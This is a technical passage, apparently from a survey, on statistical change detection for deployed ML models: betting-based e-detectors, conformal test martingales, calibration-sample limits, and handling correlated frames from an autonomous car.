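A bettor who starts when the car is first deployed is slow to detect a late change. While the miss rate is 10%, the expected wealth stays at 1, but only because of a few very lucky runs. In a typical run, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.116 per case at the stake of 2.22. If the miss rate rises to 30% after 1,000 healthy cases, the bettor's wealth takes about 820 more cases to reach 10,000. After 10,000 healthy cases, it takes about 7,600. The test by Timans and colleagues uses this bet and starts at deployment, so a long healthy period delays its alarm. Their bettors can reduce the losses by adjusting the stake to past data.

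An e-detector avoids the problem by starting a new bettor at every case, each with one fresh unit. Whenever the change comes, one bettor is just starting. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a non-negative process M that satisfies

E_∞[M_σ] ≤ E_∞[σ] for every stopping time σ,

under every distribution that counts as "no change". Adding up the wealth of all the bettors gives such a process. By time σ they have received σ units in total, and none of them can expect to have made a profit, so their expected total is at most E_∞[σ].

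The detector raises an alarm at the time τ when M first reaches A. As with Shiryaev–Roberts, the average run length is then at least A:

A ≤ E_∞[M_τ] ≤ E_∞[τ].

When all the bettors use the same stake on a given case, the detector doesn't need to track them separately. The total follows the recursion

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × L_t, with M_0 = 0.

Keeping only the richest bettor gives another e-detector,

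M_t = max(1, M_{t−1}) × L_t, with M_0 = 0.

These are the Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM recursions, with the bet in place of the likelihood ratio. As before, the sum is the better choice when A is the only threshold available. Lorden's method of starting a new test at every observation is also an e-detector, but a crude one, because each bettor's wealth counts as zero until that bettor's test rejects.

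For a lifetime target, the bettors must split a single unit of starting wealth. The bettor who starts at case s receives a share π_s, the shares add up to at most 1, and the alarm comes when the total wealth reaches 1/δ. The total is then an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* makes π_s proportional to 1/(s × (1 + ln s)²), which shrinks only slightly faster than 1/s. With δ = 1% and a change after 10,000 cases, the bettor who starts at the change receives about one two-millionth of the unit. The delay is about 124 cases, including the time needed to make up for this small start. A single bettor who started at deployment with the whole unit would again need about 7,600.

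### Covering an unknown size of change

The stake of 2.22 is best only if the new miss rate is 30%. If the rate rises to 15%, wealth at that stake tends to shrink, and the alarm won't sound without a chance run of misses. Choosing the best λ in hindsight would break the guarantee, for the same reason as with GLR. After one miss, the best stake would have been 10, which multiplies wealth by 10. After one hit, it would have been 0, which leaves wealth unchanged. At a miss rate of 10%, the expected factor is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the bettor would profit on average even when nothing has changed.

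Engineers can instead divide the money among several stakes in advance, run one recursion per stake, and average the results. The average is also an e-detector. With K equal shares, it is always at least 1/K of its best component, so the alarm comes no later than when that component reaches K × A. Compared with using the best stake alone, the mixture delays the alarm by at most about ln(K)/D cases. The table shows this for A = 10,000 and a mixture of the four stakes in its second column, using the average growth rate as in the 60-case calculation.

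| New miss rate | Best λ | Delay with the best λ | Delay with λ = 2.22 | Delay with the mixture, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.56 | 753 | no steady growth | 866 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 207 | 493 | 239 |
| 30% | 2.22 | 60 | 60 | 69 |
| 50% | 4.44 | 18 | 22 | 21 |

The mixture adds about 15% to each delay but protects against a badly chosen stake. It also needs four times the computation, which is still very little because the recursion is simple.

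Shin and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses the stakes and shares from the smallest and largest changes the engineers care about. If nobody can name a smallest change, their adaptive version adds stakes for ever smaller changes as monitoring continues. The number of stakes grows logarithmically with the number of cases. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* spreads the money continuously over all stakes, following Thomas Cover's 1991 universal portfolio for investors. In the long run, this method's wealth grows at least as fast as it would with the best fixed stake, whatever the new distribution is.

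The bettor can also learn the stake from past cases. If q̂ is the share of misses among the last w cases, the natural choice is λ = (q̂ − m)/(m(1 − m)), or zero when q̂ is below m. As with adaptive CUSUM, the bet remains fair, but the stake is too small for a while after a change. This lag adds the window's length to Shin and colleagues' bound on the delay, although longer windows often did better in their simulations.

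Learned stakes have another drawback when the detector adds up the bettors' wealth. While the stake is zero, the total M grows by exactly one per case, so a detector that never bets would be certain to raise a false alarm at case A. This doesn't violate the run-length guarantee, but engineers may not expect an alarm that reflects no evidence. Using the maximum instead of the sum avoids this, because the maximum stays at 1 if the detector never bets. If each bettor instead learns only from cases since its own start, the bettors' stakes differ, the simple recursions fail, and the work per case grows with the number of bettors.

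In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) also let the bettor learn what to bet on. Before each text or image arrives, the bettor uses past data to choose a function that should take larger values after the change. The payoff depends on the function's value for the new item minus its average under the old distribution. That average isn't known exactly, so they estimate it from a calibration sample that must not be used to choose the function. In three real text and image streams, including one from software that drafts doctors' notes, learned functions detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. When the shift affected only a few easily described features, monitors that used features proposed by a language model were fastest.

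The guarantee is weaker, because Zhou and colleagues prove run-length control only in the limit of a large calibration sample. They report that 30 cases were enough in their experiments. But the error in the estimated average stays the same however long monitoring continues, so 30 cases may not be enough for an average run length in the millions. The monitor can also raise an alarm at harmless shifts, because its null hypothesis is that the distribution hasn't changed.

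### Delay bounds and tests

The figure of 60 cases ignores random variation in the bettor's luck. For a known stake, Shin and colleagues prove an upper bound on Lorden's delay:

delay ≤ ln(A)/g + v/g² + 1,

where g and v are the mean and variance of ln L after the change. In the example, g is 0.154 and v is 0.383, so the bound is 60 + 16 + 1 = 77 labelled cases. It requires cases after the change to be independent draws from one distribution, unaffected by earlier data, and it requires g to be positive.

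A mixture has a similar bound with a larger first term. If the engineers know only that the new miss rate is between 15% and 50%, about 14.2 replaces ln(A) = 9.2 in the formula, and the bound for a rise to 30% becomes about 109 cases. This increase lets the guarantee cover the whole range. The four-stake mixture in the table seems to need fewer extra cases partly because one of its stakes happens to be exactly right.

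For general bounded losses, the best achievable growth rate is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and any distribution that satisfies the promise m. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* proves that, as A grows, a detector for bounded means attains the corresponding limit on detection delay, ln(A) divided by this divergence. A bettor who knows only m is therefore asymptotically as fast as any detector that must be valid for every distribution satisfying the promise.

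Shin and colleagues also simulated a win rate that rises from 50% to 60%, with A = 500 and 5,000 runs per setting. A CUSUM detector given both rates had a worst average delay of 91 observations, and the GLR detector had one of 124. Both used exact thresholds found by simulation. The betting mixture was given only that the new rate was between 51% and 99%, and its sum version used the simple threshold A. It still performed well, and for changes near observation 500 it was faster than the CUSUM detector. In most settings it also had the fewest false alarms before the change.

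Shin and colleagues' example with real data uses the margin of victory or defeat in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. Before the change, the expected margin given the earlier games is at most −1 point, and the detector is designed to catch a rise above +1. They assumed that no margin exceeds 80 points and rescaled the margins to lie between 0 and 1, so the bound of −1 becomes m ≈ 0.494. They set A to 1,000 games, more than 12 regular seasons, and their algorithm chose 190 stakes.

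The sum version raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, during the first season after the star player LeBron James returned. The maximum version, with the same threshold, did not raise one until February 2016. Given only wins and losses, both versions raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season. This shows that the method can run on data whose distribution is hard to model, but one well-known change is weak evidence of its accuracy. The first alarm came within five seasons, or at most 410 games. With A = 1,000, the bound allows the probability of a false alarm by then to be as high as 41%.

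### What the bets assume

The false-alarm guarantee doesn't require independent cases, and the distribution can vary from case to case, as a basketball team's results can when its form and injuries change from week to week. The guarantee also requires no assumptions about the new distribution or the change time, which can even depend on earlier data. Only the delay bounds need such assumptions.

However, the promise must hold for each case given all earlier ones, which is stricter than holding on average. In the earlier day-and-night example, the car misses 10% of pedestrians on average but 37% after dark. At the stake of 2.22, about 37 pedestrians in a row after dark would trigger the alarm, even though the overall mix of day and night hasn't changed. Engineers who don't want this alarm can set a separate m for each condition.

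The calibration sample also affects the choice of m. With 1,000 calibration cases, the true miss rate could easily be 11% or 12% from the start. Setting m to 12% allows for this, but it increases the delay in detecting a rise to 30% from 60 cases to 80.

Every bet needs a true outcome, so the 60 cases are all labelled. Ramdas shows that the false-alarm limit can be measured in labelled cases instead of elapsed time, provided that engineers decide whether to label a case before they know its outcome. If they label one pedestrian in sixteen at random, the car passes about 960 pedestrians during the delay.

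Finally, the engineers must be able to state "nothing has changed" as a restriction on the data, such as a bound on a mean. Shin and colleagues list other restrictions that allow useful bets, including symmetry around zero, independence of two quantities and equality of two parallel streams. The reverse change, in which the data start to satisfy such a restriction, can be much harder to detect. For example, Shin and colleagues know of no powerful method for detecting a change from dependence to independence. For independent data, *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* determines exactly which hypotheses permit a test that is certain to detect every violation eventually.

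If the loss has known limits but no value of m can be guaranteed, a detector can bet against every possible old mean at once and use the smallest total. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* proves that this achieves the usual ln(A) delay, but only if there are enough cases before the change to estimate the old mean. The exact versions are also slow, because their total computation grows with the square of the number of cases. For the full distribution of nonconformity scores, engineers have no bound to bet against, but they can bet on how each new score ranks among earlier ones.

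## Testing against a calibration sample when the old distribution is unknown

Such bets are possible because the ranks of exchangeable scores follow the same distribution whatever P is. If nothing has changed, the newest position error is equally likely to have any rank among the errors so far, from smallest to largest. A bettor who expects errors to grow can therefore bet on high ranks at fair odds without knowing P's density or a bound on its mean.

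### Conformal test martingales

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced this kind of bet in 2003. The detector starts with the n calibration scores, ranks each new score among all earlier ones, and then adds it to the comparison set. For the t-th new case, the rank on a scale from 0 to 1 is

u_t = (number of earlier scores below the new one + V_t)/(n + t),

where V_t is a random number between 0 and 1 that spreads each rank evenly over its interval. If there are nine earlier scores and the new one exceeds seven of them, u is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8. The detector breaks ties at random.

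If the data are exchangeable, the ranks are uniform between 0 and 1. They are also independent, because the newest score's place carries no information about how the earlier ones were ordered. A simple bet multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(u_t − ½),

where the stake λ is between −2 and 2 and the bettor chooses it before seeing the score. A uniform rank averages ½, so the bet is fair. Any other non-negative payoff that averages 1 over the interval is fair too. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at a wealth of 1/δ keeps the lifetime false-alarm probability at or below δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the same limit without the random number V_t, provided that the payoff never falls as the new score becomes more extreme.

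Because the detector is this general, it reacts to any change in the scores, harmful or not. However, *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights the ranks so that the monitor can adapt to mild changes in the inputs.

### New data contaminate the comparison set

After a change, each new score joins the comparison set, so later scores are increasingly compared with other scores from the new distribution, Q. Suppose the change would raise the average rank from ½ to ½ + s if the comparison set contained only old scores. With N old scores, the j-th score after the change has an average rank of only about ½ + s × N/(N + j), because scores from Q have an average rank of ½ when compared with each other.

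This limits the total evidence. With the best stake, each case with a small rank shift s adds about 6s² to the logarithm of the wealth. These contributions shrink, and over an endless stream after the change they add up to only as much evidence as N uncontaminated cases would provide. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in a normal score moves the average rank by 0.028. With 1,000 old scores, the logarithm of the wealth then levels off near 4.8, barely above the 4.6 required for an alarm at δ = 1%, and a typical alarm takes nearly 30,000 cases. With 10,000 old scores, it takes about 1,070.

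Experiments show the same fading. In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) changed a stream at step 300 and plotted the average rank, which jumped and then sank back towards ½. Podkopaev and Ramdas started their martingales on healthy data before a harmful shift early in deployment. This helped, but only a small fraction of the 50 runs detected a shift that cut the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

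### Losses before the change delay the alarm

A long period before the change reduces contamination, but it also reduces the bettor's wealth. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the detection delay can then grow in proportion to the change time ν. In their example, the bet is exactly right for the new distribution, yet for any fixed c < 0.09, the probability that the delay exceeds cν approaches 1 as ν grows.

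The 9% comes from dividing the average loss by the largest possible gain. In the healthy period the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.041 per case on average, and no case after the change can raise it by more than 0.459. Assuming that every case brings the largest gain is generous. The average gain just after the change is also about 0.041, so the typical delay is at least as long as the healthy period.

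The loss depends on the sizes of the bets. For a mixture of bets that includes sufficiently cautious ones, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that a window slightly longer than √(ν ln ν) is enough. But an ordinary mixture of two bets can have a delay proportional to ν, because before the change most of the remaining money ends up with whichever bet loses more slowly, and that may be the wrong bet for detecting the change. The same problem affects Vovk's versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, which divide the current wealth by its past values instead of spreading fresh money over the bets. For these, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct cases where the delay is of order √A instead of ln(A).

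Their remedy is to start a new bettor at every case, as with bets on losses, and give each one a fresh mixture. For late changes, this reduces the delay to the shortest possible, about ln(ν)/D for a lifetime target and ln(A)/D for a run-length target.

To reach these limits without knowing Q, the detector must also estimate which ranks have become more common. It builds a histogram of the ranks in the previous block of cases and reorders the rank positions so that the more common ones come last, which means the bettor only has to bet on high positions. The reordered ranks stay uniform under exchangeability because the detector fixes the order before the next rank arrives.

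Learning the score from the earlier observations themselves would not be safe. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give the example of a score that is 0 for every value already seen and 1 for any other value. With continuous data, each new case would get the top rank even if nothing had changed.

The simulation of the restarts used a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, δ = 5% and 50 streams for each change time. Both detectors used the same single bet, and the simulation ended 5ν cases after the change.

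| Healthy cases before the change | Detected, single start | Detected, with restarts | Median delay with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | no alarm within 1,250 |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 0% | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

The comparison overstates the benefit of restarting, because the bet is so aggressive that a typical healthy case loses almost two thirds of the wealth. Smaller bets would have lost far less before the change. The simulation also tested fixed scores, not the learned reordering for which the optimal delay is proved. The first row probably shows the effect of contamination, which restarts do not fix. With only 250 old scores, a detector that misses the first few dozen new cases soon has little change left to detect.

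### Keeping the calibration sample fixed

Engineers can prevent contamination by ranking every new score against the calibration sample alone, but the ranks are then no longer independent. If the calibration errors happen to be a little smaller than usual, new errors will keep ranking too high, and a bettor who notices this can profit even though the distribution hasn't changed.

With n calibration scores, this bias in the average rank is typically about 1/√(12n), or 0.009 for n = 1,000. The bettor's log-wealth can then grow by about 1/(2n) per case, causing a false alarm after about 2n × ln(1/δ) cases. For n = 1,000 and δ = 1%, that is 9,200 cases, or 15 minutes at ten frames per second. Shaer and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the naive method exceeds its false-alarm limit, most severely when the calibration sample is small.

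Their conditional conformal martingale charges every bet for the possible bias.

1. Let F̂(x) be the share of calibration scores that are at most x, and F(x) the true probability under P.
2. Calculate a band ε such that F̂ and F differ by at most ε everywhere, except with a small probability γ over the draw of the calibration sample. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives ε = √(ln(2/γ)/(2n)).
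3. For each new score x, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(F̂(x) − ½) − |λ|ε, with λ small enough to keep this factor non-negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

If the band holds and nothing has changed, F̂(x) averages within ε of ½, so the charge is at least as large as any expected profit from the bias. Shaer and colleagues also prove that the test is certain to eventually detect any shift large enough to outweigh the charge, with a bounded expected delay. In their experiments, the test detected shifts faster than standard conformal martingales once the calibration sample had more than about 500 scores.

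For n = 1,000 and γ = 5%, ε is 0.043. The martingale cannot reliably detect a change that moves the average rank by less than ε, however long it runs. For normally distributed scores, this limit corresponds to a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would take more than 2,300 calibration scores.

The charge also makes it harder to detect changes that matter for coverage. Suppose the car's miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%, while the errors within the hits and within the misses keep their old distributions. The average rank then rises by 0.05, but only 0.007 remains after the charge. Even with the best stake, an alarm at δ = 1% would take about 17,000 cases. A direct bet on misses would need about 100 cases if the engineers assumed an old miss rate of at most 10%, and about 180 if they allowed for up to 12%.

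### Restarting portfolios

The conditional martingale also loses wealth before a late change, because the charge applies to every non-zero stake. Shaer and colleagues limit these losses by setting small stakes to zero and placing no bets during a warm-up period. The user must choose the cut-off for small stakes, the length of the warm-up and two other settings, and good values depend on how long the healthy period will last.

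Liu and colleagues remove these settings by treating the bet as an investment, so the user sets only δ and γ. A bettor with stake λ effectively keeps part of the wealth in cash and puts the rest into one of two assets, the largest allowed bet on high ranks or the largest allowed bet on low ranks. Cover's universal portfolio can spread the money over all fixed mixtures of cash and the two assets. Liu and colleagues start one such portfolio at every case and keep the money for future starts in cash. Not knowing ν lowers log-wealth by about ln(ν) + 2 ln(ln(ν)).

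Liu and colleagues simulated a shift of one standard deviation after 4,000 healthy cases. The restarting portfolio detected 90% of changes within 72 observations, and the conditional martingale did so within 245.

They also tested both methods on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. The score was an image classifier's reported uncertainty, so the test needed no labels. Up to 8,000 clean images came before images with the most severe corruptions, and the experiment covered 15 types of corruption and ten random seeds. With 1,000 calibration images and the longest clean period, the median delay was 51 images for the restarting portfolio and 245 for the conditional martingale. Within 100 images of the change, the restarting portfolio had detected 82% of the corruptions, while neither the conditional nor the standard martingale had detected any.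 The older methods did better only when the change came after just 125 images, because their warm-up protected them from early losses.

All false-alarm rates stayed below the 5% limit except that of the standard martingale with 4,000 calibration images, which was 10%. This is weak evidence of a fault because the clean images probably depended only on the seed, so the 10% would represent one false alarm in ten independent streams.

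The restarting portfolio has the same blind spot of width ε. Its total computation grows slightly faster than the square of the number of cases, which is manageable for thousands of images but not for a year of camera frames.

### Calculating exact odds for the next rank

Charging for the worst possible bias is cautious. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate the exact odds instead. The n calibration scores divide the range of possible scores into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the t-th new score falls into gap j with probability

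(1 + N_j)/(n + t),

where N_j is the number of earlier new scores in that gap. Kuang and Xia prove this with Bayesian updating of the unknown gap probabilities, but counting places gives the same answer. The new score is equally likely to take any of the n + t places among all earlier scores, and a gap that already holds N_j new scores contains N_j + 1 of those places.

Suppose there are three calibration errors, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres, which create four gaps. A bettor who suspects that errors have grown puts 60% of their wealth on the gap above 0.8 metres and splits the rest equally among the other three. Each new case multiplies the wealth by the share bet on the gap its error falls in, divided by that gap's probability.

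| New error | Gap | Probability beforehand | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 m | above 0.8 m | 1/4 | 2.4 | 2.40 |
| 0.9 m | above 0.8 m | 2/5 | 1.5 | 3.60 |
| 0.4 m | 0.2 to 0.5 m | 1/6 | 0.8 | 2.88 |
| 1.3 m | above 0.8 m | 3/7 | 1.4 | 4.03 |

The probability of the top gap rises after the first case because a large error may also mean that the three calibration errors were unusually small. If the bettor had wrongly used a probability of 1/4 throughout, the wealth would have reached 7.4 and overstated the evidence.

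1,000 calibration scores leave too many gaps to bet on each one separately, so Kuang and Xia choose a feature of the rank in advance, such as its height or its distance from the middle, and bet on whether this feature will exceed its predicted average. An algorithm adjusts the stake based on past results. The distance feature detects the shaking camera, which doubles the spread of the signed errors but leaves their average rank at ½. Engineers can split the money between the two features to detect both shifts in the average rank and changes in spread.

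In nine simulated settings with a shifting mean and n = 1,000, the height feature needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than the conditional martingale to reach 80% detection. In three settings where the new distribution was symmetric around the same centre, the height feature and the conditional martingale both had almost no power after 1,000 observations. The distance feature detected nearly all of these changes.

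Kuang and Xia then used very small calibration samples and severely corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C, a set similar to ImageNet-C but with smaller images. The table shows how many images were needed to detect 80% of the corruptions.

| Calibration images | Height feature | Both features | Standard martingale | Conditional martingale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40 | 176 | not reached in 5,000 |
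| 30 | 23 | 28 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 40 | 94 |

Samples this small are the least favourable for the conditional martingale, because ε is 0.30 at n = 20. The corruption also began with the first image, so the test did not cover late changes.

Some contamination remains even with the exact odds. Each score that falls in a gap raises that gap's predicted probability, so the predictions gradually adapt to the new distribution. By Kuang and Xia's formula, the expected payoff after an immediate change shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), much as it does for the standard martingale. For a late change, their bound on the delay grows roughly with √ν, because the bettor starts only once. Restarts should help too, because the odds are fair for a bettor who starts at any case.

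### Limits set by the size of the calibration sample

This fading is partly unavoidable. Suppose the change comes before the first new case, so the whole stream follows Q. A long stream reveals Q almost perfectly, but only the n calibration scores carry information about P. The detector must distinguish this situation from one in which the calibration scores also came from Q and nothing has changed. Kuang and Xia therefore prove that no detector with a lifetime false-alarm limit valid for every distribution can do better than the best test of whether those n scores came from P or Q. For a normal score whose mean moves by μ standard deviations, the chance of ever detecting the change is at most

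Φ(√n × |μ| − z),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. The table applies this for δ = 1%, where z is 2.33.

| Calibration scores | Shift of 0.05 standard deviations | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 80% | almost 100% |
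| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Cases before the change also carry information about P, so for a later change the same argument applies with n + ν in place of n. This is why Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove their optimal delays only for change times that grow without limit. They show that, for any fixed ν, some new distributions are so close to the old one that the detection probability is barely above δ.

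Kuang and Xia's false-alarm limit holds on average over calibration samples. A manufacturer has only one sample and might want the limit to hold for that sample in particular. Kuang and Xia prove that if the false-alarm probability must be at most δ given almost every calibration sample, whatever P is, then the probability of detecting any change is also at most δ.

The reason is that any calibration sample could be misleading. A distribution that produces scores from P once in a billion cases and from Q otherwise could, with tiny probability, produce a calibration sample entirely from P. The stream that follows would look like Q although nothing had changed, so the detector would have to stay silent. It would then also stay silent after a real change from P to Q, because the data would look the same.

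The conditional martingale avoids this result because its guarantee does not cover unlucky calibration samples. In the imagined case, the sample looks nothing like the distribution it came from, so the band fails and the guarantee does not apply. Because false alarms can also occur with these excluded samples, the false-alarm probability over all calibration samples is at most δ + (1 − δ)γ, or 9.75% if δ and γ are both 5%. Engineers who want at most 5% overall could set both to 2.5%.

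The difference matters when a fleet shares one calibration sample, because an unlucky draw biases every car's monitor in the same direction. With 1,000 cars, an average false-alarm limit of 1% allows one draw in a hundred to cause false alarms in all of them. The conditional guarantee limits the probability of such a draw to γ, and for every other draw it keeps each car's false-alarm probability at or below δ.

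| Detector | False-alarm guarantee | Needs | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal martingale | At most δ over its lifetime, on average over calibration samples | Exchangeable data; works even without a calibration sample | Early changes, through contamination; late changes, through earlier losses |
| Conformal martingale with weighted restarts | The same, or an average run length of at least A | Exchangeable data; many healthy cases before the change | Early changes, through contamination |
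| Conditional conformal martingale | At most δ over its lifetime, except for a share γ of calibration samples | Independent data; a large calibration sample; several settings | Changes that move the average rank by less than ε; late changes |
| Restarting portfolio | The same as for the conditional martingale | Independent data; a large calibration sample; computation that grows with the square of the stream | Changes that move the average rank by less than ε |
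| Predictive rank martingale | At most δ over its lifetime, on average over calibration samples | Independent data; features chosen in advance | Changes that leave the chosen features intact; small changes when n is small; late changes |

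## Keeping false alarms under control when closed-loop data are correlated

The rank-based detectors all assume that data are exchangeable before a change, and some also assume that they are independent. Frames from a moving car are neither, even when the camera, weather and streets stay the same.

Closed-loop data are correlated partly because successive frames resemble each other. At ten frames per second, a pedestrian stays in view for dozens of frames. If a dark coat makes the model place the pedestrian half a metre too far left in one frame, the model will probably make the same error in the next.

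The other reason is that the car's actions determine its next inputs. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) describe this loop for an emergency brake in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*. A network estimates the distance to an obstacle, a controller brakes accordingly, and the braking changes the next camera images. In one simulated run, the car starts 98 metres behind a stopped car and halts 1.85 metres behind it seven seconds later. The obstacle grows larger in the image throughout the run, so the order of the frames is not arbitrary.

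### How correlation inflates the false-alarm rate

The simplest model of correlated scores is a first-order autoregression, in which each score is ρ times the previous one plus fresh noise. Scores k frames apart then have correlation ρᵏ. Compared with independent scores, the variance of the mean of w scores is larger by the factor

1 + 2 × (sum over k from 1 to w − 1 of (1 − k/w) × ρᵏ).

For ρ = 0.9 and w = 100, the factor is 17.2, so the standard deviation of the mean is 4.1 times the value calculated by assuming independent frames. A two-sided 5% test that uses the calculated value rejects when the mean is more than 1.96 of those standard deviations from its old value. That threshold is only 0.47 true standard deviations, so the test raises a false alarm on an unchanged stream 64% of the time.

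| Correlation between neighbouring frames | Variance factor for 100 frames | Equivalent number of independent frames | False alarms of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 34 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 64% |
| 0.99 | 73.5 | 1.4 | 82% |

A longer window doesn't help. For ρ = 0.9, the factor levels off at 19 and the false-alarm rate at 65%.

Exchangeability tests can do even worse, because their bets can exploit the correlation directly. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with ρ = 0.9. If one score has a rank of 0.90 among many earlier scores, the next has an average rank of about 0.85 instead of ½. The best bet on the next rank adds an average of 0.83 per frame to the natural logarithm of the wealth, so the wealth passes 100, the alarm level for δ = 1%, after about six frames. Detectors that learn their bets from recent ranks may find this pattern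 even if their designers didn't intend it.

Such an alarm doesn't contradict the theory, because the 1% limit holds only for exchangeable observations, as *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) makes clear. The autoregression violates exchangeability even though its distribution is the same at all times, so violations can have causes other than the distribution shift, concept drift and other non-stationarities that *Betting on Moments* (2026) names. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the purpose of these tests more exactly, as detecting any failure of exchangeability. The test is therefore right to reject, but a rejection doesn't tell the engineers whether the environment has changed, which is what they wanted to know.

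### Why coverage survives

The same correlation harms the 90% coverage of the prediction regions much less. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) explains why using the switch coefficient, which measures how far a series is from exchangeable once a gap separates its earlier and later parts.

1. Take the n calibration scores and the new score in time order.
2. Delete g consecutive scores, which leaves an early piece and a late piece with little dependence between them.
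3. Compare two arrangements of the same length. In one, the early piece comes first, so the new score is last. In the other, a late piece comes first and an early piece ends with the k-th calibration score.
4. Calculate the total variation distance between the distributions of the two arrangements, and average it over all k. This average is the switch coefficient Ψ_g.

For exchangeable scores, Ψ_g is zero. For correlated scores it is small once g is longer than the memory of the process. If the score uses only the current case and the model was trained on separate data, coverage is at least

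1 − α − min over g of (g/(n + 1) + Ψ_g).

The first term in the brackets is the loss from deleting scores, and the second is the loss from the remaining dependence. For a stationary series, Ψ_g is at most twice the β-mixing coefficient, a standard measure of the dependence between the past and a future that starts g steps later. In the autoregression with ρ = 0.9, the best gap for n = 1,000 is about 40 frames, and the guaranteed coverage is about 85%. For n = 10,000, the guaranteed coverage is over 89%.

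These are worst-case figures, and the actual loss may be much smaller. But Barber and Pananjady construct series where the loss is about a quarter of the bound, so no general result could improve the bound by more than a constant factor. When the model was trained on the data just before the calibration sample, their bound also includes a gap between the training data and that sample, because the first calibration scores may depend on the training data.

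Barber and Pananjady's theorems concern only coverage, which depends on a single comparison between the new score and a threshold. A larger calibration sample makes the effect of short-range dependence on that comparison negligible. A shift test, however, adds up evidence over many frames, so it also adds up the error from treating them as independent, and more data do not restore its false-alarm guarantee.

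The guarantee that still holds is also less useful to the planner than it sounds, because misses come in runs. With ρ = 0.9 and a 10% miss rate, the frame after a miss is also a miss about 70% of the time. Runs average about three frames, compared with 1.1 if frames were independent.

### Thinning the stream

The most direct remedy is to keep only every g-th frame. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation between retained frames falls below 0.01 at g = 44, or one frame every 4.4 seconds.

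*A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems* (Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) estimates from the data how far apart in time observations must be for the usual kernel test to apply. It measures how strongly observations a given time apart depend on each other, using the same kernel distance as the MMD, and then runs the test on observations that are far enough apart. The method outperformed standard baselines at detecting from raw motion-sensor data whether a person was walking with a knee brace. It assumes that each system has settled into a stationary distribution with no transients, but a car that brakes, turns and accelerates spends much of its time in transients.

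Thinning lengthens the delay. For a shift of one standard deviation and an average run length of A = 1,000,000 frames, the ln(A)/D formula gives 20 retained frames, or 88 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for independent frames. Most of this increase is unavoidable because correlated frames contain less evidence about a lasting shift. Even a detector using the exact autoregression would need about 52 seconds.

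### Testing whole episodes

Engineers can also treat each drive as one observation. Luo and colleagues did this by using one image per episode, but this approach discards most of the data.

Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, keep the data within each episode. They monitor a trained controller's rewards, which measure its performance at each step. Their examples include HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 1,000-step episodes. The rewards stay correlated for hundreds of steps, and the correlation depends on the point in the episode as well as the distance between steps, so no single thinning gap would suit the whole episode.

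The test uses reference episodes to estimate the mean reward at every step and the covariance matrix Σ of the rewards across steps. Its statistic is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights 1ᵀΣ⁻¹, where 1 is a vector of ones. This gives less weight to steps that are noisy or that mostly duplicate information from other steps. If the rewards are jointly normal, no test at the same false-alarm level is better at detecting an equal drop at every step. If half the steps have three times the standard deviation of the rest and all steps are independent, the plain average needs about 2.8 times as many episodes as the weighted sum to detect a small drop.

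Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold by resampling whole episodes, which preserves the correlations within each one. The test can raise an alarm partway through an episode, and in their experiments it sometimes detected changes orders of magnitude faster than standard tests. The guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm over a chosen number of episodes, not over the monitor's lifetime. They used up to 10,000 reference episodes, though 300 gave reasonable results for HalfCheetah. A manufacturer can easily record 300 drives, but it would be hard to make them independent if they all took place on the same few routes during the same week.

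### Testing the residuals of a dynamics model

If engineers can predict the next score from the past, they can monitor the prediction errors, called residuals. In the autoregression, the residual is the new score minus 0.9 times the previous one, and the residuals are independent. Ranks, bets and CUSUM then work as before. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) gives an example in which the observations stay correlated over very long periods, but a predictor that captures the persistent part leaves independent scores.

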